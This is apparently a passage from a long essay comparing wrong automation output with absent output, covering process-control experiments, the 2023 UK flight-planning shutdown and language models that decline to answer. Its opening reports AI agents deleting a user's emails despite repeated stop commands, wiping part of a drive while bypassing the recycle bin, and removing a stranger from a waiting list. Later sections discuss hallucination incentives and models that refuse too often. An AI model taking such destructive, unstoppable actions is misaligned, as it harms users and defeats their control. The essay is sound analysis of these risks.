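Sometimes there is time to intervene but the controls do not work. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It deleted more than 200 emails beyond recovery before she ended the process from her computer. The deletions were an automation error, and the stop command could be called an automation failure because it did not respond when she expected it to. She had detected the error and knew how to correct it, but could not do so from her phone.

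Autonomy also changes what needs repair. At low autonomy it is usually a statement, which the provider can in principle withdraw, though the withdrawal may not last. Microsoft's Copilot accused a German court reporter of committing the crimes he had written about, and the false claims came back three days after their removal. At high autonomy it is more often an action, and whether it can be reversed depends on what it left intact. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing the stored files of a single project, deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

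For actions like these, detecting, explaining and then correcting the error comes too late to save what the agent destroyed. An explanation can still reveal other damage and help prevent a repeat. To prevent the loss itself, the user would have had to catch the error in the agent's plan before it ran the command. When the person harmed is someone other than the user, they may never have had that chance. In another incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then reported that it could not restore the stranger's place.

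## Experiments comparing wrong automation with absent automation

An experimenter can test whether an automation error or an automation failure is harder on the operator by making one aid break down in both ways, on the same task, for people who expect neither. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) did this in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, using an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system.

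### "Gone" and "wrong"

Participants looked after an environmental system like those that keep the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause. A control group did this unaided throughout. The others had an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, the aid stopped advising one group ("gone") and gave another group incorrect advice ("wrong").

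Wickens and colleagues call both the wrong advice and the missing advice automation errors. Under McBride and colleagues' definitions, only the wrong advice was an automation error, and the missing advice was an automation failure.

While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with a lower workload than the control group. When it gave wrong advice or none, diagnosis became slower, less accurate and more laborious. People who got no advice took longer and lost some accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

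This is what one would expect from each group's situation. An operator who gets no advice knows she has no diagnosis and can fall back on the methods the control group had been using all along, though she may be slow to start after several trials of relying on the aid. An operator who gets wrong advice has a diagnosis that looks just like the earlier correct ones, so nothing prompts her to make her own. If she doesn't check it, her skill at diagnosing faults doesn't help her.

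The control group matters because part of the drop in performance when an aid disappears is just the loss of its help. Suppose people diagnose 80 percent of faults correctly without an aid, 98 percent with it and 74 percent just after it vanishes (these figures are invented). The fall from 98 to 80 is due to losing the aid's help, and only the remaining 6 points are due to having depended on it. If wrong advice brought them down to 40 percent, they would score 40 points lower than if they had never had an aid.

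An earlier experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, used the same logic to study errors of omission, comparing people with and without an aid on the same events. Those with the aid were more accurate overall (about 89 percent against 84), but they also overlooked events because they had the aid, rather than through general carelessness.

Wickens and colleagues took the delay in the "gone" group as a sign of complacency. But people may have been waiting for the advice to appear, which would be sensible after several trials in which it always had. The difference matters because a person who is waiting will start work once she realises that nothing is coming, while one who has stopped following the process has to catch up with it first.

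In earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, people had more reason to expect one kind of breakdown than the other. Anyone who has already received wrong advice twice will be on guard against a third time. The 2015 experiment avoided this flaw by giving each aided person only good advice before a single breakdown, either wrong or missing advice.

This design shows only how people react the first time, on one task. The result must also depend on the fault. A wrong diagnosis would fool few people if an obvious reading contradicted it, but might fool nearly everyone if only one obscure reading did. How conspicuous the missing advice is could matter too. These participants had a fault to diagnose and were used to receiving advice, so they had good reason to notice when none came. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of harm, because in a plant where every minute of delay does damage,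 a slow correct diagnosis could be worse than a quick wrong one that someone soon corrects.

### How many people follow a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, show how many people can be misled by wrong advice, even after a warning. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits by itself, but nine malfunctions, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, could upset it. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the cause, send the right repair order, and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. All the readings needed for a diagnosis were available, but each one appeared only after a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds. Students also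 had two small side tasks.

There were four groups of 14 students. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, and the third had an aid that also listed actions to take. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. The researchers told the students with aids that the diagnoses were highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each one before sending a repair order.

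The session had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with aids, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis: six with the plain diagnosis, seven with the list of actions and five with the aid that did the repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

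Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, so failing to look does not explain most of these mistakes. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. The eleven seem to have looked at the readings without taking in the information. An employer who counted how often operators opened the right screens would wrongly conclude that these students had monitored the aid well.

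In the fifth block, everyone diagnosed six more faults without an aid. The students who had used aids were as accurate as in the first block, and faster. The only sign of harm was in the group whose aid had carried out the repairs. These students let the oxygen level stray outside its limits for slightly longer than in the first block, while the other two aided groups had improved. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this harm as weak.

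In the same students, a wrong aid caused many misdiagnoses, but an absent aid caused no measurable loss of accuracy. This agrees with the result for "gone" and "wrong", but the comparison is less even because the absence always came after the wrong diagnosis. By then, students had learned that the aid could mislead them and had practised for two more hours. The absence also started with a new block, after a short break, and lasted for six faults, so it resembles the planned withdrawal of the polyp-finding software in the trial by Pedersen and colleagues more than a crash in the middle of a job.

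### The lumberjack claim

The students whose aid had done the most handled the system worse than the others when they had to work without it. Christopher Wickens, who led the "gone" and "wrong" experiment, has long argued that, in general, the more a machine does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it breaks down. He compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The tree's height represents the degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage.

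Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives several reasons why performance drops more when a higher degree of automation fails. People look less at a process when a machine is managing it, so they are slower to notice trouble. They also understand its state less well, because people remember what they have done better than what they have watched, and their manual skills fade.

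One experiment used a simulated robotic arm, like those that astronauts use on a space station. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some steered with an orange line showing the recommended path, and others let an autopilot follow the line. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh its coordinates were wrong and the path led into a table. The experimenters had also disabled the warning that the arm was too close to an obstacle. More automation had made the earlier trials quicker and more precise, but people with the autopilot did worst on the last one. The orange line alone improved the earlier trials somewhat and did little harm on the last.

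People steering by hand also received the wrong coordinates, which makes the comparison fairer. Wickens calls this event an automation failure, but by the definitions of McBride and colleagues it was an automation error, because the autopilot worked perfectly and followed a line that led to the wrong place. The same difference in terms applies to another of his examples, in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one aircraft too close to a third. In the same talk, Wickens also calls it an automation failure when a calculator's battery dies, so the "fall" in the slogan covers both errors and failures.

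#### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the claim is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured performance in too many different ways to average, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did. They gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

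| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The signs are all as the lumberjack claim predicts. But the middle row covers only people who had to resume the whole task by hand, as happens after an automation failure. The researchers put following wrong advice in the bottom row, as a sign of poor situation awareness, and combined it with quite different measures, such as questions about the state of the system. The meta-analysis therefore has no separate figure for how well people recover from automation errors, and cannot show whether a high degree of automation makes errors or failures worse.

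Using ranks also discards the size of each effect. The students in Berlin whose aid had done the repairs diagnosed faults as well as ever without it, and were only slightly worse at controlling the oxygen, but the meta-analysis gives their experiment a tau of −0.82. An experiment with only two conditions can only have a tau of 1, 0 or −1, however small the difference.

The most quoted finding of the meta-analysis is that performance after a breakdown falls much more once automation goes beyond analysing information and begins to choose actions. Six experiments compared conditions on either side of that boundary. Their average tau for working by hand after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and one is the oxygen experiment. Two experiments are very little support for a rule about where designers should stop automating.

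The individual experiments are more informative about wrong advice than the averages are. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended actions. Rovira and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that wrong advice on military command decisions did the most harm when it was a single specific recommendation.

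The experiment by Manzey and colleagues does not fit this pattern. The proportion of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids, and it was lowest, at 36 percent, for the most automated aid. This may be because all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and an aid that also carries out the repair gives students no more reason to believe its diagnosis. In the icing study, by contrast, the more automated aid gave pilots a second piece of wrong advice to follow.

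Complete breakdowns have also produced the opposite result. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found that people recovered better after losing an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it than after losing one that only advised. People with the more automated aid had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But they had a fixed interval to veto its actions, so the aids also differed in time pressure, and Manzey and colleagues think this makes the result hard to interpret.

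#### The nuclear crews

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and one of the other four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the claim on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant, using a system that could carry out varying amounts of a written procedure for them. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation instead of falling. The expected effects on workload and on how well crews coped when something broke down did not appear.

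In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. One objection, which reflects the earlier dispute over definitions, was that a valve in the plant had failed, not the procedure system. They thought it quite plausible that a more automated system would help crews deal with a stuck valve if the system itself was working.

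They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, in which operators had to identify the most important readings at a given moment. An operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open or closed, which someone taking over needs to know. Operators' ratings of how out of touch they felt with the process had changed in the direction the lumberjack claim predicts. Finally, the experiment had only eight crews in each order of conditions, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and did not measure performance while everything worked.

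The point about situation awareness is good. The missing measure of normal performance seems less important, because nobody disputed that automation helps when it works. The small number of crews could explain why the effects on workload and recovery did not appear. It explains the rise in situation awareness less well, since a small sample is more likely to hide an effect than to produce a significant one in the opposite direction.

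Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still concluded that designers of complex systems have little evidence for the claim. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they went further and questioned whether classifying automation by levels is useful to designers.

They reasonably doubt that the claim holds for professional operators, but their own experiment is too weak to show that it doesn't. The dispute also leaves out automation errors. Whether or not the stuck valve counts as a breakdown of the automation, the procedure system never told the crews to do the wrong thing, so the experiment can't show how well licensed operators resist bad advice from a system that does most of their work.

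### What people learn from a breakdown

After an unexpected breakdown, people know that the automation is fallible, and what they do next depends on how it broke down. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, while misses give them a reason to rely less.

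The pump monitors described earlier show why both are a problem. With the lax threshold, the monitor detected 9 of 10 faults but gave about 50 false alarms. If inspectors tire of these and answer only half of the alarms, chosen at random, they will find four or five of the faults. The strict monitor detected only 6, but inspectors who answered every one of its alarms would find all 6. The strict monitor gave no alarm for 990 pumps, 4 of which were faulty. An inspector who stops relying on it has to examine about 250 of those pumps to find each fault.

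Wickens and colleagues report that, in earlier research on alarms, false alarms caused more trouble than misses. Even together with their own result, this does not show that bad output is always worse than none. Wrong advice harms people who believe it, whereas false alarms do much of their harm by teaching people not to believe the next alarm, which may be true. Also, an alarm that misses an event is still operating, so a miss is not equivalent to having no automation.

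#### Misses and wrong diagnoses in the same people

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an earlier version of the life-support simulation to test what people learn from an aid's misses. Their 2008 experiment had 23 participants with usable data, all engineering students. The aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed the fault. During training, it missed two of ten faults for one group, and the researchers made sure that these students noticed. It caught all ten for the other group. The researchers told both groups that the aid might break down and that they should cross-check it.

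In the test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last. Bahner and colleagues call all three events automation failures, although the aid was working throughout and the events were automation errors by McBride and colleagues' definitions.

| Breakdown | Overlooked or followed it: no misses in training | Overlooked or followed it: misses in training |
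| --- | --- | --- |
| First miss | 80% | 18% |
| Second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experiencing a miss protected people considerably more than being told that the aid could miss a fault, which did little. One miss during the test seems to have been enough, because the groups no longer differed by the second miss. Students who had experienced misses in training also looked at more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

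None of this made the students more careful about the diagnoses. Nearly three-quarters of them followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, in about equal proportions in the two groups, although the aid had just missed two faults. Most of them had not opened all the relevant readings. An earlier study by the same research group, which Bahner and colleagues describe, suggested that wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful when the aid reported no fault.

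People apparently learn to distrust the function that proved unreliable and go on trusting the rest. This resembles a loss of reliance without a loss of compliance, though Bahner and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the two are independent for simple alarms. Such selective distrust is often reasonable, since a machine can be bad at detecting faults but good at identifying them. But it also suggests that experiencing one kind of breakdown may not prepare people well for another. A pilot whose autopilot has disconnected a dozen times has learned to take over quickly, but she may have learned nothing about noticing when an engaged autopilot is flying to the wrong altitude.

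#### How trust falls and recovers

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, followed trust over a longer period. In their 2010 experiment, 88 engineering students used an aid that diagnosed faults in the life-support system and carried out the repair when they confirmed it. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis, and for half of the students it also began with one. Within each half, some students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others received twenty.

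Students who started with good advice trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. After the aid's first wrong diagnosis, at the end of the fourth block, their trust fell to slightly below where it had started. Those who began with a wrong diagnosis lost trust at once, and five correct diagnoses in the next half-hour did not restore it. Their trust recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the other group. The second wrong diagnosis reduced it again, though by less than the first.

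An early wrong diagnosis also changed what students did. Those who had received one later opened 97 percent of the readings needed to check the aid, compared with 92 percent for those who had not. Of the 44 students who had seen an early mistake, 2 followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

The number of correct diagnoses students saw before the first wrong one made no significant difference to whether they followed it. Six of 22 students followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after twenty. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected complacency to grow with every success, and this result does not fit that expectation. But the samples are too small to rule out such growth, and twenty correct diagnoses in two hours give far less experience of reliable automation than an airline pilot gets over months.

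Trust fell much more sharply than checking rose, which is a reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of use. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and says the two are often only weakly correlated. People may use automation they distrust if they are too busy to do without it or their employer insists. They may also ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the job themselves.

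The aid in this experiment never stopped working, so the slow recovery shows only how trust recovers after automation errors. Trust might recover faster after an automation failure, because an aid that stops has not given wrong advice, and its advice is as good as before once it is running again. But a user who was left without help at a bad moment might still trust it less.

### Comparing one experiment with another

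Only the "gone" and "wrong" experiment compares an automation error with an automation failure in otherwise identical groups. The other comparisons are between separate experiments, and the Berlin studies show how risky comparing across experiments is. Those studies used versions of the same simulation, and all tested engineering students who had been warned to check the aid.

| Experiment | Students' earlier experience in it | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
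| --- | --- | --- |
| Bahner and colleagues | At least two misses | 17 of 23 |
| Manzey and colleagues | Correct advice only | 18 of 42 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Correct advice only | 9 of 44 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | One wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 |

Across similar experiments, the proportion of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis they saw ranged from a fifth to nearly three-quarters. Training may explain some of this variation. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and these students opened nearly all the necessary readings, whereas those in the 2008 experiment opened about 60 percent of the relevant ones. Because the results vary so much, a researcher who compared the rate for wrong advice in one study with the rate for missing advice in another could reach almost any conclusion about which is worse.

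In the Boeing 707 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, each pilot faced both kinds of breakdown. Pilots without a warning missed far more of the breakdowns in which the autopilot stopped than of those in which it pushed the aircraft off course. This seems to contradict the result for "gone" and "wrong" automation.

Operators faced different difficulties in the two experiments. The pilots mainly had to detect the breakdown, and they had less to see when the autopilot stopped than when it was moving the controls. In the process-control task, people already knew of the fault and expected advice about it, so they could easily notice when advice was missing, but wrong advice looked like all the earlier advice.

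If this is right, missing automation should also do as much harm as wrong automation in the life-support simulation, provided that nothing alerts the operator to its absence. The misses in the 2008 experiment come close to testing this. The aid was still running, but a crashed aid would have looked the same to the students, with a quiet screen and no alarm. Of the students who had not experienced misses before, 80 percent overlooked the first one, about the same proportion as later followed the wrong diagnosis.

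## Designing which kind of breakdown the operator gets

The aid in the Berlin life-support experiments presented wrong diagnoses the same way as right ones. If its designers had made it compare each diagnosis with the readings and withhold any that did not fit, students would have faced an automation failure instead of an automation error. The experiments on wrong and absent aids suggest that many students would have coped better, as long as they noticed that the diagnosis was missing.

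A designer can make this exchange only if the system has some way of detecting that its own output is doubtful.

### How a system detects doubt

Designers can influence which kind of breakdown the operator gets by having the system compare sensors. If two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which, so the system can do little except stop using both, as the revised MCAS on the 737 MAX does. With three sensors, a system can ignore the odd one out and carry on, as the A330's computers could with a single bad airspeed. Comparison doesn't help against a fault that affects all the sensors alike. If ice had given all the A330's probes the same false speed, the readings would have agreed and the autopilot would have kept using them.

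A validity check tests whether a value is possible, or whether the device that sent it marked it as usable. The Royal Majesty's autopilot did not check for such a mark. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a check that rejected any height below ground level during an approach might have kept the autothrottle from cutting the power. Validity checks can also reject good data, as when one silenced a correct stall warning on Air France 447.

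A program that estimates probabilities can use confidence thresholds. Gun-detection software might raise the alarm by itself above 95 percent confidence, raise no alarm below 20 percent, and pass everything in between to a person (these figures are invented). This works only if the program's confidence is a good guide to how often it is right.

When a system detects a problem, it can disengage completely or fall back to a reduced function. A drug pump that loses its pressure sensor can continue at a preset rate, and a car that can no longer steer reliably can slow down in its lane. A fallback gives the operator more time, but it can also hide that a function has stopped.

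### When stopping pays

Whether a system should stop depends partly on the expected harm if it continues. In a simple model, this harm is p × u × E, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, u is the chance that the operator misses the error, and E is the harm a missed error does.

If it stops, the operator has to take over, which costs F in time, effort and risk. There is also a chance s that nobody notices the stop. Assume for simplicity that an unnoticed stop does as much harm as a missed error. Stopping then pays when

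p × u × E > F + s × E.

Suppose E is 100, F is 4 and operators miss half of all errors, so u is 0.5. If operators notice every stop, the system should stop whenever the chance of an error is above 0.08. If they overlook one stop in twenty, the threshold rises to 0.18. For an output with a 0.10 chance of being wrong, the expected loss from continuing is 5. The expected loss from stopping is 4 if operators notice every stop and 9 if they overlook one in twenty.

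| Chance that the operator misses an error (u) | Stop above, if every stop is noticed | Stop above, if 5% of stops go unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.10 |
| 0.5 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.18 |
| 0.1 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.90 |

Dividing both sides by u × E shows that stopping is worthwhile only when p exceeds F/(u × E) + s/u. The second term does not depend on the harm from an error (E) or the burden of a handover (F). With s at 0.05 and u at 0.5, it is 0.10, so the system should not stop when the chance of error is below 0.10, even if handovers were no burden at all. If people overlook stops more often than they overlook errors, s/u is greater than 1, so p can never reach the threshold and stopping is never worthwhile.

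In the Boeing 707 simulator, pilots who got no warning overlooked a stopped autopilot far more often than a drifting one. By this model, an engineer who could detect the drift but could not warn the pilots should have left the autopilot engaged.

The model assumes that an error does no harm if the operator catches it, but checking takes time and the operator may catch the error late. It also assumes that u, s and F are fixed. The design may change u and s. If a system withholds its doubtful outputs, the operator sees fewer errors and may check the remaining outputs less. If a system stops too readily, operators may learn to restart it without looking into why it stopped. F depends on how much else stops at the same time.

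### The UK flight-planning shutdown

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control shut itself down because of one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The shutdown affected over 700,000 passengers, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator. NATS is the company that controls most UK airspace.

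An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to each country concerned. The NATS software then looks for the points where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace, so that it can extract the British part of the route for the controllers.

The software found the entry point. To find the exit, it looked for a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not in that plan because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

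The primary system raised a critical exception, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. A backup then took over, on separate hardware with its own power supply. This protected NATS against broken hardware, but the backup ran the same software, so it could not protect against a mistake in the program. It received the same flight plan, reached the same result and also shut down. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

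The preliminary NATS report (2023) described this as failing safely, meaning that a system stops and waits for a person when it cannot continue in a demonstrably safe way. Controllers never saw the impossible route, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the shutdown. For the operators, the software had turned an automation error into an announced automation failure.

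During the failure, staff could type in only about 60 flight plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times, so NATS had to limit the number of flights, first to 360 an hour and by 13:00 to 30 an hour. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel estimated that the failure cost airlines about £65 million and that the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million.

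#### One plan or all of them

There was good reason to doubt the flight plan, but the problem concerned only one flight. Swanwick, the control centre near Southampton, had seven terminals for manual entry, which together could handle 60 plans an hour, so each plan took about seven minutes. Setting aside the Los Angeles flight would have taken roughly that long, whereas stopping everything cost tens of millions of pounds. In the model, F was therefore far smaller for setting aside the one plan than for stopping the whole system.

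NATS gave the panel two reasons for stopping everything. The exception had kept the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The software also could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, added that messages must stay in order because a later message may amend an earlier one and make no sense without it.

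The second reason is the strongest. If the software had begun to misread every route, carrying on with the next plan would have been dangerous. But a program could set aside the first plan that failed, and stop completely only if others failed in the same way. The other objections show only that quarantining a plan would have required a more complicated design. After long discussions with NATS, the panel still thought the design should have isolated the data. NATS itself had written in its preliminary report that identifying and removing the message would clearly have been a better way to handle this particular error. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that its design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the primary system.

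The software should have been able to handle duplicate waypoints, since NATS's design document covered them. The manufacturer failed to include the necessary logic in the code, and neither company's tests caught the omission. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one exposed the gap.

#### The fallback

The controllers' system stores four hours of flight data, which let them keep working after the shutdown. This reduced function buys time, but the stored data grow less accurate as aircraft change speed, height or route. Unless someone corrects the data, the controllers will eventually see wrong information, and the failure will have led to the errors that the stored data were supposed to prevent. Staff therefore spent most of their typing capacity updating flights already in the air. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there would be too many changes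 to keep up with by hand, however much data the system stored.

NATS estimated that doing 80 percent of the software's work by hand would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, and would produce more typing mistakes. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile.

#### Restarting it

The shutdown set off alarms, so it was easy to detect, but explaining it took more than four hours. A message system kept the flight plan in a queue until the software had processed it, so each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan arrived again and the software shut down again. The engineer with more detailed knowledge of the software was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. The engineers did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer then found the solution in about 30 minutes, by its own estimate.

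A failure can also be announced to some people but not to others. NATS's engineers knew at once, but NATS did not hold its first call with airlines and airports until more than three hours later, and several smaller companies first heard about the failure from the news. Most of them told the panel that an earlier warning would have let them prepare, even if the problem had come to nothing. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, so it faced the usual tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

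### Language models that decline to answer

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, must either stop or continue at every question. If it gives a false answer, that is an automation error. If it replies "I don't know" to a question its user reasonably expected it to answer, that is an automation failure, though a mild one. The user can see at once that there is no answer and can look elsewhere, so s is close to zero, and F is the trouble of looking.

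If a question has no answer, replying "there isn't enough information" is correct, so that refusal is not a breakdown. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice clinical questions after removing the right answer and offering "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option 38 percent of the time. GPT-5 picked one of the wrong answers about 81 percent of the time.

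#### Why models guess

Part of the explanation is how developers score language models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (hallucinations are confident, plausible falsehoods), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. On one set of factual questions, this scoring slightly favoured OpenAI's o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

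They propose subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and stating the penalty in the question. A model with probability c of being right then has an expected score of c − L × (1 − c) points if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should answer only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Unlike the model for stopping a machine, this scoring counts every wrong answer as harmful, whether or not the user would have caught it.

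Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to make models decline to answer. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined otherwise. The table shows the results on 4,326 short factual questions, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
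| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. The check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. But it lowered the share of right answers, the usual measure, for all four models.

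The check works like a comparison of two sensors, which can't detect an error that both share. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by reproducing common human misconceptions, not only by guessing at random. A model that has learned a misconception will probably give it both times, so the two answers will agree. This may explain some of the wrong answers that remained.

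#### Do models respond to the stakes?

The evidence conflicts on whether telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to make it decline when unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models almost never declined to answer, and their share of wrong answers hardly changed as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

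The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the stakes rose, though not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The two experiments used different questions, and Kalai and colleagues expressed the stakes as credit for declining. This gives the model the confidence level it needs to answer, whereas with only a penalty, the model has to calculate that level. Either difference might explain why the results differ.

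Models can also decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Yet refusals can reduce false answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly, but Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions in 30 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models tell users where to find the answer when they decline, which would make it easier for the operator to take over.

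The balance has improved quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the autumn of 2026, the leading score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), even though the firm had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

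Two of the leading models reached high scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which implies that about 22 percent of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top net score, 54. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 11 percent of the time and otherwise refused or gave a partial answer. Together these figures imply that it was right about 59 percent of the time and wrong about 5 percent. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer Claude because it more often gives one, but Gemini would probably be better for someone who will act on the answer unchecked.

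### Showing confidence and reasoning

Besides answering or stopping, a system can give its output with a sign of how sure it is, such as a percentage or the words "I would guess". This lets the operator decide how sure is sure enough, which is useful because the operator may know better how much harm an error would do. But it only works if the operator reads the number and the number is accurate. If outputs marked "90 percent" are right only six times in ten, operators who learn this are right to ignore the number. Those who don't will be worse off than with no number, because it gives them a reason not to check.

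Showing an aid's reasoning is meant to help people judge each piece of advice on its merits. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the two after weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. All participants saw the aid's scores, and half also saw how the aid had reached them, including which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The aid was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions.

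When the advice was good, people using the fuller display accepted the right plan and correctly judged the information behind it 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent with the simpler display. They also decided faster. With the simpler display, people used good advice less well when it came from the less reliable aid, and the fuller display removed this difference.

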